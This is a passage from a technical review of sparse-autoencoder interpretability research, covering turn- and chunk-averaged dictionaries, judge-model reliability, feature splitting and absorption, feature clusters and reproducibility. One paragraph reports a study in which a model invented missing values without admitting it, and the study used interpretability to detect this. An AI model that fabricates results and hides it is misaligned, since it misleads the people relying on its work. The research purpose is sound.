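Here **x̄** is the average over the turn, and **x̂**_inner is its reconstruction from the inner group, which is half of the features. The full dictionary reconstructs the individual tokens. The two tasks share one encoder and one decoder, so the inner features have to serve both. The errors of 0.116 and 0.167 are close to those of the two specialised autoencoders, which is fairly good evidence that a single set of directions can describe both turns and tokens. The last row of the table comes from a design that trains one autoencoder on the average and another on each token's difference from it.

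One of the team's examples is a chatbot's false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. (The correct answer is 88.) The turn-averaged dictionary had an active feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", and the nested dictionary had a similar one. The ordinary dictionary had only features for numbers and digits. But the top examples for the turn-averaged dictionary's feature are near-copies of the same puzzle, so the feature may respond to the puzzle rather than the mistake. Testing it on a correct answer to the same puzzle would show which.

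The turn-averaged dictionary also found sensible subjects in two documents of 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of its average training example. The researchers picked these two by hand from around 50.

### Smooth or scattered

The temporal and turn-averaged designs assume different things about how features for meaning behave. Bhalla and colleagues expect these features to change smoothly, because a passage about photosynthesis stays on that topic from word to word. Der and colleagues object that conceptual features in ordinary dictionaries often activate at scattered positions. Training that rewards similar activations at neighbouring positions would work against such features, whereas an average over the turn is the same wherever the activations occur.

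Neither paper settles the matter. The objection rests on the team's experience with ordinary features. The team gives no figures for this, and those features come from the disputed training method. Both kinds of feature probably exist. The context-binding features that Sun and colleagues found stay active over long runs of tokens, while a feature for factual errors might reasonably activate only on the wrong numbers in an otherwise accurate answer. A model may mark the subject of a passage on only some of its tokens.

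### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

*Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) compares these approaches. All its autoencoders have 65,536 features and are trained on the same billion tokens, at the same layer of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The new designs use pairs of neighbouring chunks, each 32 to 512 tokens long, from the same document. The Qwen model processes the two chunks separately, so the vectors for one contain no information from the other.

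| Design | What it reads | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | The average over chunk A | The average over chunk A |
| Cross-Chunk | The average over chunk A | The average over chunk B |
| Joint-Chunk | The average over chunk A | Both, with only the first half of the dictionary available for B |

Cross-Chunk training also runs in the other direction, from B to A. If chunk A of a contract contains "hereby" and chunk B doesn't, a feature for that word does little to help predict B, but a feature for legal text helps. So does a feature for anything else the two chunks share, such as their language, layout or a frequent word.

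The most direct evidence on the question of model or method is a blind check of 1,000 random features per dictionary. A language model read ten passages that strongly activated each feature. The feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept or function and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation, was enough to explain them. Of the Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. The margin of sampling error for each figure is about three percentage points.

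The training method therefore accounts for a good part of the features' tendency to follow words, though about two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still fail the test. A feature can also count as high-level without following the whole document. One for words about illness could pass, because the rules allow related words as long as they share a concept. The judge was also not shown which tokens were active, which makes it harder to recognise what an ordinary feature responds to.

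The temporal design did no better than the ordinary one here, at 16.8%. This is weak evidence that features for meaning are scattered, because the contrastive loss applies to only a fifth of the temporal dictionary and the check sampled all of it. Even a large improvement in that fifth would have had a modest effect on the total.

### Tests that resemble the training

The retrieval test uses one chunk of a document as a query to find another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks share few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder, the best of the token-level designs. Random guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

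Cross-Chunk has an advantage in this test because it is trained to predict one part of a document from another. The result shows that this skill carries over to new documents, but it is weaker evidence of what the features represent. The comparison also uses the whole list of activations, so it could succeed even if no single feature represents a subject.

A test on scientific papers is less similar to the training task. The team took each paper's ten nearest neighbours, measured by feature activations, and counted how many came from the same field. The share was 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, 67.8% for the temporal design, 66.7% for BatchTopK and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Predicting a neighbouring chunk helped a little. Averaging alone did not help, even though Mean-Chunk had a larger share of high-level features.

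The paper also defines a measure of how well a feature follows documents, called persistence lift:

lift = P(on in two neighbouring chunks) − P(on in two chunks from different documents)

Suppose 10% of all chunks come from cookery documents, and a cookery feature is on in all of those chunks and no others. Its lift is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. A feature for "the" that is on in every chunk has a lift of 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the second term prevents a feature from scoring well just because it is always on.

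Cross-Chunk had the highest average lift, but this is another result that its training directly favours. A dictionary can also have a higher average lift because its features are on more often, even if they follow documents no more faithfully. A feature that follows its documents perfectly but is on in only 1% of chunks has a lift of 0.0099, about a ninth of the cookery feature's.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

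The backtracking test mentioned earlier also comes from *Beyond Token Scale*. In backtracking, a writer revises an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. For each dictionary, the team chose the feature that best picked out backtracking and set a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A language model then rewrote 100 held-out passages to keep the backtracking but remove words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages. The BatchTopK and temporal features detected it in under 5%, no better than their false-alarm rate on ordinary text.

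This test provides evidence that the word-injection tests lack, because it removes the cue words and keeps the reasoning. It was harder for the older designs, though, because the new versions had to leave out both the usual cue words and the words on which the BatchTopK and temporal features had peaked. Nobody removed the words that contributed most to the Mean-Chunk feature. The team acknowledges that the test centres on the older designs' cue words, but argues that this realistically represents a search for reasoning that lacks such words.

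Another set of passages kept the cue words but removed the reasoning, so a good feature should stay off. The paper averages the detection rate on the first set and the rejection rate on the second across five kinds of reasoning, including planning and induction. The average was 46.6% for BatchTopK, 25.9% for the temporal design, and 59.2% to 64.0% for three versions of Joint-Chunk. A feature that never came on would score 50%, so the Joint-Chunk features do only moderately better than that on this measure. The temporal features had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which included the cue words.

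Part of the difference may come from how the team scored the features rather than how it trained them. For token-level designs, the main test used the highest activation at any token, which favours features that spike on one word. When the team instead averaged BatchTopK activations over chunks and reset the cutoff, the BatchTopK feature rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages that had only the cue words of backtracking, but it also missed 31 points more of the original backtracking passages. The temporal feature changed by no more than five points on either measure.

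### Models as judges

Language models write the labels in all these studies and usually grade the results. Der and colleagues had Claude summarise 2,000 chat turns under 24 headings, such as subject, tone, structure and certainty. In one test, a judge had to match a list of feature labels to the right turn out of ten. In the other, it compared two lists and chose the one that described the summary more completely.

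| Features | Right turn out of ten | Average win rate for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary, ranked by highest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, ranked by total activation | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, ranked by total activation | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, ranked by highest activation | 57.3% | 3.4% |

The turn-averaged features describe a turn more fully, but ordinary features identify it better because they capture its unusual details. Ordinary features would be better for finding one particular letter in an archive, and turn-averaged features for checking the tone of a thousand replies.

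The completeness result depends on how the researchers prompt the judge. In an appendix, the turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons when Claude Sonnet answered freely, but only 49.1%, about chance, when the researchers supplied the opening words of its answer. With Claude Haiku, the same change raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%. The team concludes that Sonnet is unreliable when continuing an answer someone else has begun. That is plausible, since the turn-averaged features won in the other three set-ups, but the size of their advantage remains uncertain.

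To avoid relying on a judge, the team also used a text-embedding model to measure the similarity between labels and summary entries. Turn-averaged features again scored highest, but only narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.617 to 0.658 for the rest. This measure still relies on the labels, and the model that wrote them was given whole turns for the turn-averaged features but marked tokens for the others. Marked tokens can hide a document-level feature, as in the "hereby" example, so some of the difference in scores may come from how the labels were written.

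*Beyond Token Scale* used the same labeling instructions for every design, but the model was told to look for a topic, style or purpose and not for a trigger word. A feature that follows one word is therefore likely to get a poor label.

### Choosing how much text to average

For some questions, averaging is the wrong choice. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a method that has no features. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to try to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt vector accurate. Bazzani and Mossing applied the method to Qwen3-8B in situations where they knew what the description should reveal.

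For the first test, the researchers used 20 versions of the model that had each learned to keep a word secret. Descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. As they averaged the vectors over more tokens, the secret word appeared less often.

The second test used clerical tasks that the model could not complete because a tool was broken or some information was missing. Sometimes the model invented a value and didn't admit it. The researchers averaged over windows centred on the invented value, and another model judged whether the descriptions revealed the invention. Here, the descriptions revealed the invention more often as the windows widened, then less often once the windows extended beyond the invented passage.

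Both results fit the arithmetic of the 100-token example. As the window grows, information present at only one token shrinks in proportion, while information present at every token keeps its strength and details of individual words cancel out. The right width therefore depends on how much text the property covers. The fabrication results varied greatly between training runs, so the exact width at which they peaked is uncertain.

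The researchers recovered some of the lost information by training a new version partly on averages of 4 to 256 tokens. It found the secret word in wide windows more often than a version trained only on single positions. The single-position version had evidently failed in part because it had not been trained on averaged vectors, much as the ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructed turn averages poorly.

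The same study gives some evidence that individual positions hold information about the whole document. The researchers gave Qwen descriptions of the vectors at four to eight random positions in a text and asked it to guess a fact about the author, such as native language or historical period. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text. A property of the whole document can therefore be readable at scattered tokens, even if no single feature in an ordinary dictionary follows it.

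### Whether the model uses what an average contains

An average over a passage could reveal its subject even if the model doesn't represent subjects. Averaging the embeddings of a recipe's tokens, before any layer has processed them, gives a rough record of which words occur, and "flour", "oven" and "stir" are enough to identify a recipe. A feature trained on averages might therefore be a summary of the vocabulary produced by the autoencoder. Training the same autoencoder on averaged embeddings would be a useful control. More direct evidence requires changing the vectors and observing what the model does.

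*Priors in Time* reports one such experiment. The researchers assigned familiar words to the nodes of a small network and gave Gemma a long random walk through it, written as a list of words. From the list, the model learned which words could follow which. The researchers then replaced part of the last token's representation with the corresponding part for a different node. When they replaced the part their method labels predictable, the model's next prediction changed to fit the new node for four of the nine nodes. When they replaced the novel part or used ordinary features, it did so for none. The model therefore seems to use some of the slow information, but the edit failed for more than half of the nodes, and it changed a whole pattern of activations rather than one feature.

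Der and colleagues tested links between features in different layers. They used gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, to predict how strongly a feature in one turn affects another feature deeper in the network. They then added a small amount of the first feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the second feature. Across 36,000 interventions, the second feature almost always rose or fell as predicted. The predicted and measured sizes of the change also agreed fairly well, though less so for turn-averaged features than for ordinary or nested ones.

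This confirms that the predictions are accurate, but it is weak evidence that the model uses these particular features, because gradients can predict the effect of a small push in any direction, including a random one. In a related test, the researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 instructions and asked questions that each called for one of them. The relevant instruction's share of the predicted influence on the output rose by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features, and by almost the same amounts with ordinary ones.

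Steering gives stronger results. Bhalla and colleagues amplified about 30 features in Gemma 2 2B and had another model grade whether the resulting text contained the intended concept and was still coherent. Their temporal features gave a better combination of the two than Matryoshka features. When strongly amplified, the temporal feature for medical case reports still produced a readable account of a patient's chest X-ray, while the closest Matryoshka feature produced repeated digits.

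The team attributes the result to steering switching a feature on at every token, which is normal for a steady feature but abnormal for one that follows a word. That is reasonable, but the comparison is not limited to high-level features. Going by the numbering, seven of the 29 temporal features listed in the appendix are low-level, including those for vaccines and smells.

*Beyond Token Scale* ran a larger test on 1,000 features from each dictionary. A judge compared each steered text with the unsteered one, and a score of 50 meant no change. Mean-Chunk features had the highest average. The study kept each feature's best score out of at least five steering strengths, so a lucky result at one strength could set the feature's score. This raises the averages for every design and makes the ranking more trustworthy than the scores.

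As with the earlier clamping experiments, removing a feature would better test its role in ordinary text. If the model uses a passage-level feature for legal text, for example, removing it should worsen predictions on legal documents more than on other documents with the same common words, just as removing language features mainly worsened predictions in the target language.

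## What groups of similar features show

Most of the tests described so far examine one feature at a time. But dictionaries contain many similar features, such as the hundred-odd features for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found in one of theirs. A group of these features could therefore follow a property of the whole document even if no single feature in the group does.

### Three kinds of similarity

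Researchers group features by their direction, by whether they are active on the same tokens, or by whether they are active in the same documents. For direction, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder columns:

cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ) = (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) / (‖**d**ᵢ‖ ‖**d**ⱼ‖)

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

For co-occurrence, one common measure is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If *a* counts the cases where both features are on, *b* and *c* the cases where only one of them is on, and *d* the cases where both are off, then

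φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

A case can be a token or a block of text, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose there are 100 blocks of 256 tokens, and ten of them are mathematics. One feature is on at "the" in mathematics and another at "=" in mathematics. Each is on at ten tokens in every mathematical block and nowhere else:

| Unit counted | Both on | Only "the" | Only "=" | Neither | φ |
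|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
| Tokens | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25,400 | −0.004 |

The two features share every document but never a token.

A group of features with similar directions may share a word or a subject. Suppose each direction combines a subject and a word on perpendicular axes, with weights of 0.6 for the subject and 0.8 for the word. The features for "the" in mathematics and "=" in mathematics then have a cosine similarity of 0.6² = 0.36, while those for "the" in mathematics and "the" in recipes have a similarity of 0.8² = 0.64. Grouping by direction would put the two "the" features together first. If the subject had the larger weight, the two mathematical features would come together first.

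### How one feature becomes several

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues followed this for base64 in dictionaries trained on the same one-layer transformer:

| Features in the dictionary | Features for base64 |
|---|---|
| 512 | One, which seems to be on at every token of a base64 string |
| 4,096 | Three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, one for strings that encode ASCII text |
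| 16,384 | Many more |

The three features in the middle row together seem to cover the same tokens as the single feature above them. The letter and digit features promote mostly the same tokens, but the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit can't follow a single-digit token.

The third feature puzzled the researchers at first. They found that one token it responded to strongly encoded six spaces. They then decoded the top examples for all three features, and only the third feature's examples contained readable ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation. The original feature had therefore split in two ways. The letter and digit features are token-in-context features, while the third responds to what the string encodes, which a reader can decode only four characters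 at a time.

Features for mathematical and scientific prose divide by subject. To trace these features across dictionaries, the team compared two features at a time, computing the cosine similarity of their activations on only the tokens where the first was active. They repeated this for the tokens where the second was active and kept the higher similarity. A narrow feature can therefore match a broad one even if the broad one is also active on thousands of other tokens.

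The general feature for "the" in mathematical prose, described earlier, comes from the smallest dictionary. The 16,384-feature dictionary has separate features that promote "dataset" and "classifier" in machine learning, "quotient" and "subgroup" in abstract algebra and topology, and "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" in physics. The features don't form a simple tree, because some merge as others split.

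### A document's subject in many small pieces

Splitting affects features for words as well as features for contexts. The smallest dictionaries contain features that seem to activate on every instance of one token, such as a "P" that begins a word. In larger dictionaries, these are replaced by features for "P" in particular contexts. Bricken and colleagues note that families of features often start as pure token features or pure context features and become token-in-context features as the dictionary grows. Whether a feature seems to follow a word or a document therefore depends partly on dictionary size.

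A large dictionary can represent a document-level property without having a single feature for it. For example, with 20 subjects and 50 common words, a dictionary would need 70 features to represent each subject and word separately, or 1,000 to represent every combination. If it represents the combinations, topology has 50 features, each active on one word in topology texts. Someone who examined these features one at a time would find 50 word features with low sensitivity for topology. Their sum, however, would be positive at all 50 words in topology texts and zero elsewhere.

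That sum would not show that the model represents topology as one thing, since either the model or the autoencoder may have combined the subject with the words. The different predictions don't show which one did, because a merged feature would promote "quotient" and "subgroup" even if the model only added a direction for "the" to a direction for topology.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of narrow features, that the model packs similar ones tightly together, and that a small dictionary summarizes the set. If they are right, the broad feature is an approximation of the narrow ones. The splitting would look the same if the autoencoder did the merging, but then the narrow features would be the less faithful ones.

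### Gaps left by absorption

After an ordinary split, each new feature can still have an accurate label. Feature absorption is more troublesome because the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some examples that fit it. For instance, the "starts with S" feature described earlier didn't activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues measured both effects using spelling, which has clear right answers. They trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from *k* features. If adding a second feature improved the classifier by more than a set threshold, they counted the letter as split. The second feature helped considerably for L but made little difference for N. They also measured how often a letter's features failed on a word because another feature had absorbed the first-letter information. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones.

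The same thing could happen to a feature for legal text. If the dictionary also has a feature for "hereby" in contracts, the general legal feature might stay off at "hereby", even though it is one of the most typically legal words in the document. A plot of the general feature's activations would then show gaps where a reader would most expect it to be on. We can't learn from spelling tests how often this happens to document-level features, but the possibility is a reason to check similar features before concluding that a feature doesn't follow the document.

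### Neighbourhood maps

Researchers often map features when there are thousands of them. Bricken and colleagues combined the directions from three dictionaries and used UMAP, a method that places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. Features for base64 and for Arabic script formed tight clusters. Templeton and colleagues mapped features from Claude 3 Sonnet in the same way and also found neighbourhoods of related features. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, features spread out to keep their overlap small.

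UMAP preserves close neighbours better than large distances, so the shapes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. Combining dictionaries of different sizes also guarantees some clusters, because a broad feature from a smaller dictionary will be close to the narrower features that replace it in a larger one. However, related features do have small angles between them, and this doesn't depend on the plot.

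The angle between two features can be small for reasons other than shared meaning. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature for full stops, whatever the setting, should make a space and a capital letter more likely to follow. Features with similar effects on the output are likely to have similar directions, so a group of nearby features may reflect what comes next in the text as much as what the text is about.

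Neighbourhoods can also arise without a language model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, took chunks of Wikipedia text, recorded which of 10,000 common words each contained, but not their order, and trained a small autoencoder to compress these lists. When it compressed each list to 200 numbers, the words formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 numbers the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training also penalised large weights.

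Directions overlap because overlap is useful when words occur together. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of one word helps the autoencoder reconstruct the other. Overlap also reduces the total squared weight. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length one requires squared weights that total about 10,000, while a projection onto the 1,000 strongest patterns in the data requires only 1,000. A neighbourhood of features may therefore mainly show which words tend to occur together, though a language model that had learned about the subject would presumably have such neighbourhoods too.

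### Regions of features that share documents

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that are active in the same documents also have similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and took up to four 256-token blocks from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block. They then computed the phi coefficient for every pair and used a clustering algorithm to divide the features into two or three groups, which they call lobes.

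When the team sorted the features into two groups, one was more active in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three groups, the English group split in two, one for short messages and dialogue, including chat logs and parliamentary debates, and the other for scientific papers. To name the groups, the team ran another 10,000 documents through the model and checked which group had the largest share of its features active in each block.

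The clustering used no information about the features' directions, yet each group also occupied its own region on a map of those directions. The team made the map with t-SNE, which has much the same weaknesses as UMAP, but they also tested the match without it. They clustered the features by cosine similarity and compared the result with the original groups, and they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The results were better than those of random controls by 954 and 74 standard deviations, respectively.

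Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but this comparison is an easy test to pass, because with 16,000 features even a modest association can lie many standard deviations from random. The researcher also chooses how many groups the algorithm returns, so the number of regions is not a finding. However, the team found the code and mathematics group with all five measures of co-occurrence it tried, which suggests that at least this division is robust.

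Much of this structure could come from the data. The Pile mixes programming sites, papers and chat logs, so features that respond to their different vocabularies will be active in different blocks whatever the model does. But the model seems to add some structure too, because features with similar directions co-occurred more strongly in layer 12 than in layer 0.

A feature's lobe is weak evidence of whether the feature follows one concept or the wider document. A feature for "+" and one for closing brackets would both belong to the code and mathematics lobe, although each responds only to a symbol. The lobe as a whole can still indicate the kind of document, as the 50 topology features do in the invented example. Li and colleagues say their results raise the question of whether single features are the most natural unit.

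### Weekdays in a circle

Some groups of features seem to contain information that no single member has. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction. A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with many features, each covering a short stretch, because two features for the axes would both be active for most points on the circle. Neighbouring features will have similar directions, so clustering by cosine similarity should group them together.

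Researchers divided the features of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's vectors using only that cluster's features and plotted the result. Three clusters formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. The researchers also ranked all the clusters using a statistical test for groups that can't be divided into independent or mutually exclusive parts. The day cluster ranked 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th. They found day and month circles in Mistral 7B too.

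A token-level feature can be correctly labeled "Monday", but only the group of features for the days of the week shows that Monday comes between Sunday and Tuesday.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's vector to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. A circle taken directly from the clustered features worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task.

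GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a circle can exist in a model that can't do this arithmetic. The explanation may lie in the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that embeddings learned from such counts must vary as sines and cosines. The two strongest coordinates of month *t* are proportional to

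cos(2π*t*/12) and sin(2π*t*/12)

which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. The circle survived in word embeddings of moderate size even when the team deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. Prieto and colleagues got a month circle from their word lists as well, with "Christmas" on December's side. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that produces the circle of fifths from the way musical chords occur together.

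The circular shape can be misleading because it suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something, such as late on Monday. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* by moving the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states.

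Naming a time of day moved the vector towards a neighbouring day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

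Their last experiment concerns how models combine a word with its context. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the preceding text moved all seven points mostly by the same amount in the same direction. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. This is roughly what would happen if the model added a component for the context to a component for the day. If the same holds for "the" in mathematics, the autoencoder probably causes much of the merging. But the comparison covers only one set of words and two dimensions of the model's vectors.

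### Families in text embeddings

Document-level features split in larger dictionaries, just as token features do. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports this splitting in autoencoders trained on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. Each feature therefore has a single activation per text, and the paper calls these features document-level. It also reports families of related concepts that form hierarchies. When the features are arranged by how often they are active together, the families appear as separate blocks.

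Here too, the families of features may largely reflect which texts were collected. If papers on galaxies are a subset of papers on astronomy, features for the two subjects will form a small hierarchy in any method that detects both. Placing related features next to each other in a table of co-occurrences also makes blocks easier to see. A feature with a single activation per text could still be a word detector, because an embedding can record that a text mentions "galaxy" without representing the text's subject.

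These features had higher interpretability scores than features from language models. This may be partly because a judge can see everything the feature responds to, whereas a short window around a token often leaves out context that a language model's feature depends on.

### Different features from different training runs

If single features were the model's own units, training a second autoencoder on the same data should recover them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7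 each time. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, where each had about 32,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One run had a feature for "the" and other common words in formal and legal language, with a detection score of 0.91. Its closest match in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem. Someone looking for legal language would have found a token-in-context feature for it in one dictionary and possibly nothing similar in the other.

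Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature in all the other runs. They compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to have the same match, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

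The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. The main experiment used TopK autoencoders. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the vectors less accurately. In an untrained GPT-2, most features were unstable, although their labels could still score well. Reproducibility therefore separates trained models from random ones, which label scores often fail to do.

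Together, the unstable features span a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built from their directions. The main directions of this subspace in one run described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own, so these features are not simply noise.

An artificial system of 100 features shows how this can happen. Eighty were in general position in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane in every run but divided it into features differently each time.

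The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is large, which makes the result less striking. By the team's measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of vectors pointing in random directions. The close match between runs is still informative. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

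The amount of training data has a separate effect. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. They used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Shared by the strict rule |
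|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK dictionary's reconstruction was close to the reference's, but the two dictionaries shared only one feature in 45. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has found reproducible features. A loose match between two features is also weak evidence of reproducibility. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematics and code.

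Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a smaller sample will eventually give the same features as a larger one, but only if training finds the best solution and only one set of features is best. The plane in the invented system breaks the second condition. If many ways of dividing it are equally good, more data won't make any of them better than the others.

### The group or the single feature

Splitting and absorption are strong reasons to analyze groups of similar features instead of single features, because a group as a whole is less sensitive to both. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds a geometric argument. If a concept needs several dimensions, several sets of features can describe it equally well, so we should expect a different set in each run. On this view, no single feature is the correct one for the concept.

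The case against moving to groups is that they would recover little about subjects or genres, because most of the features that fail to recur seem to concern spelling and punctuation. Word fragments appear in 39% of the labels of these unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Unstable features also contribute less in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and sets of unstable ones four times as large, to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

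Groups also depend on how the researcher measures similarity, where they set the threshold, how many clusters they make and how long a block of text they use. Given thousands of features, a researcher can usually find some combination that tracks a chosen property on the texts at hand. A group therefore needs testing on new texts and by intervention, just as a single feature does.

Engels and colleagues found only a few clear circles among their 1,000 clusters and say they don't know why there weren't more. Their method may have missed some, or most concepts may not need a group of features. Language, the document-level property with the strongest evidence, often doesn't seem to need one, since Deng and colleagues found a single dominant feature for most languages.
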